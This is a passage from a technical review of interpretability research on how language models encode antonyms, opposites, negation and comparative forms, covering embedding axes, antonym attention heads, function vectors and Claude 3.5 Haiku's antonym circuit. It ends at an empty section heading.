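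The two studies aren't directly comparable. One reports F1 and the other accuracy, unrelated pairs vastly outnumbered distinct antonym pairs, and Cao and colleagues had only 137 pairs of antonymous noun senses. Even so, the contrast fits the idea that Llama identifies two words as opposites when they appear together, and that their separate positions in vector space contain much less information about the relation. The low score would also make sense if each pair of opposites had its own polarity direction. No word appeared in both the training and the test data, so in that case a matrix trained on some pairs would have no information about the directions needed for others.

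### Axes between antonyms

If polarity directions do vary from scale to scale, one way to find them is to build each from several antonym pairs that describe the same property. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, did this for 28 properties, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, using embeddings, the token vectors that enter a model's first layer. Their main results concern Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They found similar but somewhat weaker patterns in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

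For each property they took ten antonym pairs and computed

d = (1/10) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻) / ‖a⁺ − a⁻‖

where a⁺ and a⁻ are the vectors of the two opposites. The division gives every pair equal weight. A word's score for the property is the cosine between its vector and d. Kozlowski and colleagues compared the scores of 301 words with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, in which about 24 people had rated each word on each scale. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the properties. An antonym axis therefore carries information about words that played no part in building it, including nouns such as "winter" that have no opposite in the ordinary sense.

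The method of the survey goes back to the semantic differential, which the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues developed in the 1950s. Respondents rate a word by placing it between two opposite adjectives, such as warm and cold or soft and hard. Ratings on different scales turned out to be strongly correlated. Osgood's school summarised them with three underlying dimensions, which recurred across many countries:

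- Evaluation runs from bad to good.
- Potency runs from weak to strong.
- Activity runs from passive to active.

*Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) relates these to three dimensions psychologists use to describe emotion: valence (how pleasant something is), dominance (how much power it has) and arousal (how excited it is).

To find out whether model embeddings have the same structure, Kozlowski and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the scores of the 301 words on the 28 axes. Three components accounted for 40% to 55% of the variance, compared with about 11% if the scores had been unrelated. The scores are thus far from independent, but three components leave out roughly half of the variance. In the survey ratings, the first three components account for a larger share.

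| Component | Survey ratings | Gemma 3 embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| First | Evaluation: "fraud" and "thief" against "graceful" and "peace" | Evaluation: bad–good is the highest-loading scale |
| Second | Potency: "lazy" and "soft" against "sword" and "army" | "Vibrancy": "plain" and "slow" against "spicy" and "fiery" |
| Third | Activity: "box" and "chair" against "tornado" and "puppies" | Roughly activity: "calm" and "slow" against "rapid" and "danger" |

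Some of this structure comes from the distribution of the words, and some from the axes themselves. For projections of the word vectors onto two axes f and g, the covariance is

fᵀ C g

where C describes how the word vectors vary. Even two perpendicular axes have correlated projections if the words form a cloud stretched diagonally between them. Kozlowski and colleagues therefore also measured the cosines between the axes. In the 12-billion-parameter model many were below 0.05, but many others lay between 0.1 and 0.3, well above what unrelated directions in so large a space would normally produce. The pattern of cosines matched the correlations among people's ratings (r = 0.76). When they transformed the vectors so that words varied equally in all directions, the scores' average correlation with human ratings fell by about a fifth. The overlaps between scales thus seem to be part of what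 the embeddings record about meaning.

They also have consequences for what the model writes. If f and g have length 1, moving a word's vector w a distance α along f changes its projection on g by α times their cosine:

(w + αf) · g = w · g + α(f · g)

Kozlowski and colleagues moved each word's vector along one antonym axis by 35% of the vector's length, then restored the original length. If that axis has a cosine of 0.3 with a second axis, the move shifts the word's projection on the second by about 10% of the vector's length before rescaling. They then prompted the model to choose which of two antonyms was more associated with the word, and measured the probability of each answer. For example, moving "winter" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to choose "kind" over "cruel". These side effects were larger for pairs of axes with a higher cosine. They averaged about 10 percentage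 points for the most closely aligned axes in the smallest model and were smaller in the two larger models.

Kozlowski and colleagues changed the model's own answers, not only a probe's. Axes nearly perpendicular to the direction of movement served as a control, since a change of the same size affected them less. The side effects show that moving the model along an antonym axis can change other properties as well as the intended one.

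### Whether any of the dimensions is magnitude

A dimension of magnitude would put "tall", "heavy", "hot" and "expensive" towards one end and their opposites towards the other. Ordering words by evaluation would give a different result, because words such as "expensive" and "dangerous" name high degrees of properties that people usually prefer to be low. A model could order every word by how good its referent is without representing how much of any property the referent has.

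Potency is the best candidate in Osgood's scheme for a general measure of amount, because people who rate something as strong also tend to rate it as big. But potency is the dimension that the Gemma embeddings do not reproduce. Their second component contrasts colourful and savoury with blank and bland. A spicy dish arguably has more flavour than a bland one, but nothing in this component suggests that it also orders heights or prices. Activity includes speed, which is a magnitude, but the component also runs from calm to excited, so it resembles arousal more than amount in general.

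The data also limit what the analysis could find. Principal component analysis can only summarise the scales it is given, and semantic differential scales measure what people associate with a word. Someone who rates "winter" as cruel isn't estimating a quantity. To detect a common magnitude, the analysis would need axes for several measurable properties, such as length, weight, temperature and price, and would have to check that they still share a component after evaluation is removed. The three components Kozlowski and colleagues found are therefore evidence for shared connotation, but they don't establish whether magnitude has a common direction of its own.

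### One direction or one per scale

It is tempting to look for a vector that turns any word into its opposite when added to it. No such vector can exist for both members of a pair. If hot + v = cold and cold + v = hot, then adding v twice must return to the starting point, so v is zero. An operation that works both ways has to reverse the polarity entry, turning (3, 1) into (3, −1) and back again. For a polarity axis u of length 1, that operation is a reflection:

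h′ = h − 2(h · u)u

All opposites might share one polarity axis, u. The cosine between "hot" minus "cold" and "tall" minus "short" would be 1 if both differences pointed in the same direction along that axis, and 0 if temperature and height had separate, perpendicular axes.

The cosines that Kozlowski and colleagues measured are much closer to what we would expect if each scale had its own axis than if all scales shared one. With a single polarity axis, every pair of their 28 axes would have a cosine near 1, or near −1 if the researchers had chosen opposite ends as positive. The measured values, up to about 0.3, still allow for some overlap. If every pair had a cosine of 0.2, for example, each axis could combine a shared direction, accounting for 20% of its squared length, with a direction specific to its scale. Evaluation is a plausible source of the overlap because it is the leading component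 of the word scores. These measurements cover only the vectors that enter the first layer, and the geometry may change in later layers.

Luisto looked for a more general shape in the difference vectors of antonyms. He used a published collection of synonym and antonym pairs, covering adjectives, nouns and verbs, and five sets of word vectors: word2vec, GloVe, BERT's input vectors, and vectors from two OpenAI text-embedding models. Without any prior projection, logistic regression (a linear classifier) was right in only 47% to 52% of cases when the test words were new, about the same as guessing. A small neural network reached 64% to 85%.

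The linear classifier's failure is weaker evidence against a common axis than it appears, because Luisto subtracted the first word of each pair from the second without first ordering the pairs by polarity. If half of the differences run from the low end of the scale to the high end and half run the other way, half of their projections on a common axis u will be positive and half negative. A linear rule based on the sign would then fail even if u were the same for every scale. A neural network can use the size of the projection and ignore its sign. Repeating the test with every pair ordered from low to high would show whether the linear classifier failed because of the ordering or because there is no common axis.

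Luisto's main observation came from plotting the differences between antonyms' vectors with UMAP, an algorithm that projects high-dimensional data into fewer dimensions while trying to keep neighbouring points together. The differences formed a curved band, which he calls a "swirl", in all five sets of vectors, and real antonym pairs lay mostly apart from control pairs made by shuffling the words. But the shape generally disappeared when he used other projection methods or compared the differences by cosine. Since cosine ignores length, the swirl may depend partly on how far apart the two words in a pair are. That distance could separate real pairs from shuffled ones even if the vectors had no polarity axis. Luisto doesn't explain the shape, and it doesn't provide a direction to test by intervention.

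In their 2021 work on classifying antonyms, Xie and Zeng assumed that different pairs of opposites differ on different dimensions. *Antonym vs Synonym Distinction using InterlaCed Encoder NETworks (ICE-NET)* (2024) describes their system as several small classifiers for different parts of the vector space and a mechanism that combines their outputs. In the results that Luisto compiled, the system reached an F1 of 0.89 with fastText vectors when words could appear in both training and test pairs, but 0.78 when they couldn't. It evidently learned something that carries over to new words, though part of the higher score came from recognising familiar ones.

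Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, grouped the token vectors of 11 models, including BERT and GPT-2, into 40 clusters per model, then looked for clusters that contained at least two of his 231 antonym pairs. Antonyms in the same cluster had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.75, compared with 0.40 to 0.50 for those in different clusters. This fits the account of antonyms as words on one topic with opposite polarity. Korun then extracted a local polarity axis for each cluster and found that the cluster's words spread along it by an average of about 0.9 to 1.1 times the cluster's radius.

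That spread does not show that antonyms are special without a comparison with axes built from other pairs. In a high-dimensional cluster, two arbitrary words typically lie about 1.4 radii apart if their deviations from the centre are unrelated, so an axis drawn through almost any two words would show a large spread. Only 3 to 11 clusters per model had enough pairs to analyse. The method also fits a separate axis to each cluster, so its results alone are not evidence against an axis shared across clusters.

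The cosines between the 28 antonym axes remain the best evidence on the question, and they favour separate directions with some overlap. Findings from inside a model point the same way. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports neurons in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that respond to the particular property on which two antonyms differ. Separate axes wouldn't require a separate mechanism for each scale, though. If u₁, u₂ and so on are perpendicular polarity axes of length 1, the matrix

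M = I − 2(u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ + …)

reverses the polarity on all of them and leaves everything else unchanged. A single attention head could in principle apply such a matrix, and so produce opposites on many scales in a model that has no common direction for polarity.

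## How a model produces the opposite of a word

To continue "The opposite of small is" with "large", a model has to use the meaning of "small" from an earlier token and detect that the task is to give an opposite rather than a synonym or a translation. A single attention head could in principle convert the meaning of "small" into that of "large".

### Heads that map a word to its opposite

The 54 word pairs described earlier come from a search for such heads in 13 models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters. The researcher passed the 108 words through each model's first block, then tabulated each head's OV scores for them. Each word's opposite was 54 places away on the list, so a head that produces opposites has its highest scores along two diagonals of the table.

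The researcher judged the tables by eye and found such heads in 11 of the 13 models. The best head in Pythia-1b ranked the listed opposite first for a little over 60% of the words. Some of its errors come from how the list pairs words. For "loud", the head ranked "soft" above "quiet". "Soft" is a reasonable opposite, but the list pairs "loud" with "quiet" and "soft" with "hard".

In the two exceptions, Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, the best heads seemed to raise every word in a category, including the word they attended to. Pythia-1b also has such a head, which raises "north", "south", "east" and "west" when it attends to "north". Larger models tended to have higher-scoring antonym heads, but the heads in the largest Pythia and GPT-2 models scored lower than those in the next largest model of each family. The researcher suspects that the largest models spread the task across several heads.

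The example with hot = (3, 1) and cold = (3, −1) shows how these heads differ. Suppose a head multiplies the topic entry by a and the polarity entry by b. When it attends to "hot", it writes (3a, b), which adds 9a + b to the score of "hot" and 9a − b to the score of "cold".

| a | b | Score for "hot" | Score for "cold" | Effect of the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | Copies the word |
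| 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 | Raises the whole category |
| 1 | −1 | 8 | 10 | Produces the opposite |
| −1 | −1 | −10 | −8 | Suppresses the word |

Here a and b are the eigenvalues of the head's matrix. To produce opposites, the head needs a negative eigenvalue for polarity and a positive one for the topic. The eigenvalues of real heads fit this idea. In the top-scoring head of almost every model, the largest eigenvalues were negative, with a size close to 1 and almost no imaginary part (an imaginary part would indicate rotation). Such a matrix reverses vectors along some directions and barely changes their length, as a reflection does. Neither a random sample of heads nor the category head in Pythia-1b had this pattern.

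Eigenvalues describe a reversal of polarity only if polarity has the same direction in the head's input and output. If polarity lay along u in the input but along a different direction w in the output, a head that produced opposites would turn u into −w and might have no negative eigenvalue. The researcher tried to isolate and manipulate the reversing directions, but the results were inconclusive, possibly because the heads also convert words from the form in which they enter the model to the form used for predictions. In an informal check, these directions changed sign between antonyms more often than other directions from the same head. The reflection explanation is therefore plausible, but no successful intervention supports it yet.

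A further experiment gives better evidence that models use the heads. In the four models with the highest-scoring heads, the researcher listed the antonym pairs one per line, replaced each head's output with its average, one head at a time, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the second word of each pair. The head with the highest OV score had the largest effect in two of the four models and generally ranked near the top. But the prompt was a list of antonyms, so a head could also matter because it helped the model recognise the pattern.

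### A vector that triggers the task

A head that always turned "hot" into "cold" would cause errors in ordinary text, so the model needs some signal for when to produce an opposite. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted such a signal from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They gave it prompts containing pairs of opposites followed by a new word, and averaged the activations at the last token in layer 12. When they added this average to a prompt with no examples, GPT-J produced the opposite of an unseen word 24.3% of the time.

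They then looked for the heads that carry the signal, using the patching method that Opiełka and colleagues later adopted. The ten heads with the largest average effect across many tasks formed a set A. For the antonym task, the function vector is

v = Σ (average output of head a on antonym prompts), summed over the heads a in A

Across six tasks, including antonyms, translation and past tenses, adding the task's function vector at layer 9 raised GPT-J's accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding a simpler vector, the average of whole activations, raised it to only 9.5%. In Llama 2 70B, function vectors raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only words the model answered correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector triggers.

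The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences, even when the sentence called for a different answer. Given the prompt "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", with a test word in place of x, GPT-J produced the word's opposite within five tokens in 2.4% of cases without the vector and 52.7% with it. The vector evidently carries an instruction strong enough to compete with the prompt's wording.

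Since no single displacement can turn both members of a pair into their opposites, the function vector must change what later layers do with the word. In the simplest case, it would switch the reflection along a polarity axis u, described earlier, on or off:

h′ = h − 2s(h · u)u

where s is 1 if the function vector is present and 0 if it isn't. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lost most of their effect when added in late layers, as we would expect if later computations have to act on them. They also found that the vectors often encoded typical answer words, but that this information alone was not enough to reconstruct a working vector.

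Later research makes it harder to regard the function vector as the model's single representation of "opposite". Opiełka and colleagues found that one set of heads drives the task and another represents it consistently across prompt formats. The choice of heads also depends on the selection method. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examines Gemma 2 2B and GPT-J, and selects heads by how far their outputs on a task differ from a prediction of their average behaviour. For antonyms, only two of the ten heads selected this way were also selected by patching.

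The top attention heads that Todd and colleagues found also attend mainly to the answers in the example pairs. The prompt "The opposite of small is" contains no examples, so the model has to get the task from the word "opposite", perhaps through other heads.

### The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024, produces the opposite of a word. They gave it equivalent prompts in English, French and Chinese. Each prompt asked for the opposite of "small" and ended with an opening quotation mark, so the next word had to be the answer.

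Their main tool was a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It reads the input to the MLP in each layer, turns it into a sparse list of feature values z, and uses those values to predict the outputs of the MLPs in that layer and all later ones:

m̂ₖ = Σ Wⱼ→ₖ zⱼ + bₖ, summed over all layers j up to k

It therefore imitates the MLPs' computation instead of describing a single activation. The version for Haiku had 30 million features. Lindsey and colleagues used it to build an attribution graph for each prompt. The graph records how strongly each active feature affects other features and the final answer. They then removed the weakest parts of the graph and grouped related features by hand. Because the graph describes an imitation of the model, they tested their main conclusions from it by changing activations in Haiku itself.

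In the French prompt, the computation runs roughly as follows:

1. At "petit", early features represent small size. The tokenizer splits "contraire" into pieces, and the early layers put them back together and activate features for opposition that also respond to other languages.
2. At the quotation mark, features in the first few layers register that the text is French.
3. In the middle layers at the same position, a group of antonym features becomes active. These features typically activate just before Haiku produces the opposite of a recent adjective.
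4. The antonym features change where some attention heads attend, which leads to the activation of features that promote words for "large" in several languages.
5. The language features and the "large" features together select the French word.

The fourth step, which changes small to large, is the one the method can't trace. The graph takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't show how the antonym features alter them. An antonym head could explain this step if the antonym features directed its attention to "petit" and its OV weights then reversed the polarity. But Lindsey and colleagues did not identify the heads involved, and the evidence for antonym heads comes from much smaller models.

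### Replacing one part at a time

If the operation, the word and the language are separate parts of the computation, a researcher should be able to replace one without changing the other two. Lindsey and colleagues did this for each part.

| Part replaced | Position in the prompt and model | Replacement | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Last token, middle layers | Synonym features for antonym features | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
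| Word | "small", "petit" or "小", early layers | Features for heat for features for small size | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language | Last token, first few layers | Features for one language for those of another | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The synonym features and the heat features came from English prompts, but they also worked in French and Chinese. In the French prompt, the model gave a French synonym, which an English-specific procedure for finding synonyms would not have produced. After the swap from antonym to synonym, the features that promote "large" became weaker, while features earlier in the computation stayed the same, as expected from the graph.

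Lindsey and colleagues swapped the operations by setting the synonym features to six times their activation in the synonym prompt, though the answer changed at about four times. One explanation for needing such strong activation is that the features captured only part of the signal, so the original operation continued in parts of the model that the swap didn't change. The swap may also have produced the answer by a route that Haiku doesn't normally use. However, the threshold was similar in all three languages, and the answers were appropriate to the word and language, which would be surprising if the swap had merely disrupted the model.

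Haiku's synonym and antonym features are more like labels for two related tasks than opposite ends of one direction, even though they have opposite effects on the answer. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and decoder vectors, which determine what it outputs. Lindsey and colleagues found that the dot products between the encoder vectors of synonym and antonym features were all positive, and the lowest one between their decoder vectors was only slightly negative. The two groups therefore respond to similar contexts, and their outputs are largely unopposed.

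The swap from small to hot is good evidence that the antonym features work on more than one scale. It is less clear how much the model relied on size and heat as properties, because many features in Haiku seem to activate only on the word "small" or only on the word "hot". Lindsey and colleagues chose the features for size and heat because those features had the most influence in the graph.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the published cases are a biased sample of the successes. The antonym circuit shows that Haiku can work this way on a simple prompt, but not how often it does.

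### What the languages share

The groups that Lindsey and colleagues labelled multilingual contain 27 features. Of these, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three graphs after pruning. A feature can therefore be active in all three languages but contribute noticeably to the answer in only one or two.

English acts as the default output language of an otherwise multilingual representation. The "large" features often have a stronger direct effect on "large" or "big" than on the corresponding words in other languages. French and Chinese answers depend more on features that promote a particular word in a particular language. The English quotation-mark features mostly work by suppressing other features that would suppress the English answer.

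Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested whether sharing depends on a dominant language. They trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the data. For each transcoder feature, they computed the share p of its active text samples that came from each language, and scored its spread by

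H = −(Σ p log p) / log 5

A feature scores 0 if it is active in only one language, 0.43 if it is equally active in two, and 1 if it is equally active in all five. The average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. Harrasse and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.2 1B and in a model they trained on only the four non-English languages. A shared middle stage evidently doesn't need English, even if English is the default in Haiku.

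One of their prompts was about the opposite of "men". As in Haiku, early features after the quotation mark indicated the language of the answer, but these features did not appear consistently in other kinds of prompt. The quotation mark may therefore partly explain why language is so neatly separated from the rest of the computation.

Studies that use short prompts may also underestimate how much of a model's internal representation languages share. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports informal experiments on paragraphs in English and French. The last sentence of a paragraph shared more active features with its translation than the first sentence did. Unrelated sentences showed the opposite trend, so the increase is unlikely to come from features that mark a late position in the text. The researchers think the model builds a fuller shared representation as it processes more text.

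### Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

Transcoder features are themselves learned through training, so it matters whether a similar structure appears in a model's own neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers prompted the model for the opposites of "big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold" in nine languages, using 54 prompts in total. For each prompt, they estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to the model's highest-scoring answers.

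They then looked for neurons whose contribution depended on the language, on the word in the question, or on the attribute, meaning the scale the word belongs to. They scored each neuron by the probability that it contributes more to a random prompt with a given property than to a random one without it. A score of 0.5 means no relation. They examined neurons that scored at least 0.9 or at most 0.1.

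Hundreds of neurons were sensitive to language, but only tens were sensitive to the word or the attribute. Language neurons were found throughout the model, especially in the last layers. Neurons for particular words were in the early and middle layers, and attribute neurons were only in the middle layers. One neuron in layer 16 perfectly separated prompts about "hot" from the rest, and one in layer 14 perfectly separated prompts about temperature from those about size and speed. An automatic description of the layer-14 neuron links it to the symbol for degrees Celsius.

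Part of the difference in numbers could come from the test, which used six prompts for each language, nine for each word and 18 for each attribute. Chance scores vary more in small groups, so a neuron is more likely to reach a fixed threshold by luck for a language than for an attribute. It also had more chances to do so, because there were nine languages and only three attributes.

The researchers found no single neuron that encodes "antonym" on every prompt, but when they asked Llama for state capitals, they found an important neuron for capitals that was active throughout. The closest match in the antonym data may be a neuron in layer 19 whose description mentions duality or contrast. Its average contribution was slightly negative for speed and temperature and zero for size, so it doesn't appear to trigger opposites in general.

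This result differs from the one in Haiku, where a group of antonym features worked in all three languages, but the two may be compatible. Llama may spread the instruction over many neurons that each contribute a little, and a transcoder can combine the activity of many neurons into one feature. Or Llama may keep the instruction in attention heads, which this search didn't examine. The evidence from Llama is also less direct, because it consists of estimated contributions and descriptions, without swaps like those in Haiku. It supports the separation of language, word and scale but doesn't show where the operation happens.

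### "Not hot" and "cold"

Negating a word doesn't always give the meaning of its opposite. Open and shut are complementary opposites, so a door that isn't open is shut. But soup that isn't hot may be cold or lukewarm. A model that always interpreted "not" plus a word as the word's antonym would therefore understand "not open" correctly but often misinterpret "not hot" as "cold".

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how models complete prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They wrote 162 questions and put each into four templates. For every question, they checked which of two answers, such as "mammal" and "frog", the model preferred with and without the negation.

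Six open-weight models chose the correct answer for 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negative ones, where guessing would give 50%. Still, adding the negation moved the models' preferences towards the correct answer in 95% to 98% of cases. If a model's score for "frog" is 4 higher than its score for "mammal" without "not" and 1 higher with it, the model has responded to the negation but still gives the wrong answer.

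Attention in the later layers contributed to errors on negative prompts by promoting words that commonly occur with the negated one. When Zhou and colleagues let the heads from a chosen layer onward attend only to the first and current tokens, accuracy on these prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral 7B. These gains are probably somewhat optimistic because they come from the best layer for each model, but they show that the correct answer was often available before the later layers overrode it.

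A model could process "not Y" in two ways. Under suppression, it promotes everything that fits the rest of the prompt, then makes words associated with Y less likely. Under construction, it builds a representation of "not Y" that directly promotes the alternatives, so that "not gas" promotes "solid" and "liquid". Zhou and colleagues found both in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with construction contributing more. Attention first carries information about "not" to the position of Y. Heads in the middle layers then move the combined representation to the end of the prompt. In more than 80% of the examples, the output of these heads promoted words related to "not Y" and, to a lesser extent, suppressed Y.

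Negation follows a different sequence from Haiku's antonym circuit. In negation, information about the operation moves to the word's position and combines with the word there. In the antonym circuit, the instruction is active at the end of the prompt and influences what the attention heads retrieve from the word. But these results come from different models and prompts. Testing "The opposite of hot is" and "Something that is not hot is" in the same model would show whether the difference comes from the operations themselves.

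The same heads could still contribute to both. Zhou and colleagues note that Elhelo and Geva found some heads that map words to their antonyms and others that suppress the words they attend to, which hints at both construction and suppression. In the two-entry example, an antonym head turns "hot" into "cold", while removing the polarity entry gives (3, 0), which favours neither word. Neither operation represents the whole range of temperatures below hot. Zhou and colleagues' examples mostly involve categories such as animals and states of matter, so they don't show whether a model represents "not hot" as a range or moves towards "cold".

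### Opposition on a scale, or a task with word pairs

The label "antonym feature" could describe several things, including a feature for the word "opposite" rather than for the relation between words such as "hot" and "cold". Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features, lists an SAE latent of this kind at the input to GPT-2 small. According to an automatic description, it responds to the word "opposite". It most strongly promotes "opposite" itself, followed by "contrary" and "opposing", and it also promotes "adjacent".

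The antonym features in Haiku also work in French and Chinese. They apply to both size and temperature, and replacing them changes how the answer relates to the question. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that they are function vectors, which is a reasonable description of a signal that selects a task. But a signal to find the opposite needn't contain any information about degree. The model could find the opposite by reversing a polarity coordinate or by retrieving the word's usual antonym from memory.

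The search for antonym heads doesn't show whether the operation depends on scales, because the researcher didn't report results separately for each kind of opposite. A head could have succeeded mainly on the gradable pairs.

Words of different intensity would provide a sharper test. If a model reflects a word across the middle of a scale and preserves its distance from the middle, it should turn "tiny" into "huge" and "small" into "big". If it only reverses polarity, it could give "big" for both. The tests on Haiku and Llama can't distinguish these possibilities because they used only words of ordinary strength, such as "small", "hot" and "fast".

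The attribute neurons in Llama come closest to representing a scale, since they respond to what "hot" and "cold" have in common. But the temperature neuron in layer 14 contributed about equally to both words, accounting for 1.17% of the output score for "cold" and 0.91% for "hot", so it seems to indicate temperature without distinguishing hot from cold. Together with neurons for the individual words, that would be enough for a model to produce "cold" as the opposite of "hot", even if it couldn't put cold, warm and hot in order.

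## How comparative and superlative forms are encoded

"Bigger" keeps the scale and polarity of "big" and adds a comparison, which English usually marks by changing the word's spelling. A model that continues the list "big, bigger, cold" with "colder" may therefore represent one thing as colder than another, or may only have learned how English forms comparatives. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) illustrates the second possibility with an invented verb. Given the pair "try" and "trying", anyone can turn "zoop" into "zooping" without knowing what "zoop" means.

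### From offsets to linear maps

In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues showed that adding and subtracting word vectors could capture many relations between words. Applied to comparatives, the method predicts

colder ≈ cold + (bigger − big)

In 2016, researchers released the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) to test such offsets on more word pairs. It has 40 categories of 50 pairs each, including one for adjectives and their comparatives. Offsets worked better for inflection, which changes a word's grammatical form, than for derivation, which makes a new word, such as "teacher" from "teach". Park, Choe and Veitch later used BATS pairs to define directions in Llama 2 7B.

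An offset adds the same vector to every word. Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, used a more flexible approximation that also multiplies the word's activation by a matrix. Let s be the adjective's activation in a middle layer, and let o be the final-layer activation from which the model predicts the comparative. Leaving out a scaling factor, the approximation is

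o ≈ Ws + b

The matrix W measures how o changes when s changes slightly, averaged over a few example words. The vector b is the average of what remains. To test the map, researchers apply it to a new adjective and check whether the map's highest-scoring token matches the model's prediction.

Hernandez and colleagues tested how well linear maps approximate relations in language models, including those from an adjective to its comparative and to its superlative. They found that the maps approximate some relations much better than others, and that the maps are causally linked to the model's behaviour.

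Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, applied the method to BATS. In GPT-J, the maps matched the model's prediction 95% of the time on 14 relations between word forms, and 90% of the time without b. On other relations, such as facts and word meanings, the figures were 61% with b and 40% without. Xia and Kalita left out two categories, comparatives and gradable antonyms, because of preprocessing problems. The high scores therefore show only that linear maps work for changes of form similar to comparatives.

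Xia and Kalita also tried adding a constant vector to s without multiplying by W, and this failed for word forms. The failure doesn't rule out a direction for "more" within a single layer. Suppose that adding v in the middle layer turns a plain adjective into a comparative, and that later layers apply a matrix R to convert every word into the form used for predictions. Then

o = R(s + v) = Rs + Rv

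This is a map with W = R and b = Rv. Even with v, adding a constant to s would not produce o unless R left its input nearly unchanged.

Under the same account, leaving out b should give Rs, the plain adjective. But in Xia and Kalita's experiments, W alone usually gave the inflected word. W itself therefore seems to carry some information about the form for the relations they tested. It is unknown whether this is also true of comparatives.

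Scoring is another problem, because these tests usually check only the first token of the answer. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each of the maps for 47 relations in GPT-J to the words of every other relation. The map for a word's first letter also worked well for superlatives. They think this is probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the plain adjective. If a tokenizer splits "calmest" into "calm" and "est", a map that only copies "calm" is scored as correct.

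Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly extract broad properties instead of specific relations. For example, a map built to give the gender associated with an occupation worked about as well for university degrees. A high score for superlatives could also come from a general tendency to copy the word. But Xia and Kalita found that their maps favored full inflected forms over bare stems, so copying can't explain all the results for word forms.

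### Attention heads that promote comparatives

Elhelo and Geva avoided shared first tokens by using only pairs in which both words are single tokens. For comparatives, that left 44 to 48 pairs, depending on the tokenizer. Before applying a head's weights, they passed the token vectors through the model's first MLP, except in Llama 3.1 70B, where the results were better without it. They scored each head as described earlier, and a head needed seven or eight successful pairs to meet their 15% threshold.

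Elhelo and Geva found many heads that pass this test:

| Model | Heads for comparatives | Best score | Heads for superlatives | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 45 | 0.88 | 23 | 0.54 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 27 | 0.77 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pythia 12B | 28 | 0.95 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 0.60 | 10 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 | 0.57 | 21 | 0.67 |

Superlatives were not tested in the Pythia models because too few pairs were single tokens. The best comparative head in Pythia 12B succeeded on 42 of its 44 pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores also correlated strongly with what the heads wrote when the model processed text, at 0.86 for comparatives and 0.89 for superlatives.

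A head can score high without specifically producing comparatives, because "bigger" only has to be among the top 10 or 25 tokens and may rank below "big" and "biggest". A head that raises every form of the word it attends to could therefore score high for both comparatives and superlatives. A researcher looking for a head that selects the comparative would need to check whether "bigger" outranks the other two forms in the same row.

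Some heads instead lower the score of the comparative. In Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest of these scores 0.81, higher than any head that promotes comparatives. The same ambiguity applies, since a head that suppresses all forms of a word would also suppress its comparative.

To see whether the models need the promoting heads, Elhelo and Geva removed them while the model completed a list. The prompt gave "lovely" with "lovelier" and "edgy" with "edgier", followed by a new adjective. The effect differed greatly between models:

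| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After removing high-scoring heads | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 124 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Pythia 12B | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 175 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Pythia 12B clearly relies on the removed heads for this task, but it also uses them for others, since removing them lowered its average accuracy on three control tasks from 0.92 to 0.63. Only 28 of the 150 heads had passed the 15% threshold, so the drop can't be attributed to a few specialised heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, the difference between removing the selected heads and removing random ones was smaller than the variation between random trials. That model may have backup heads, or it may form most comparatives in its MLPs.

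There was no such experiment for superlatives. The model also only has to produce a word form in response to the prompt, so the result can't show whether the heads help a model work out which of two things is bigger. The later studies of linear maps don't address this either, because they examine a layer's whole activation rather than each head's contribution.

### Sparse autoencoder features for comparison

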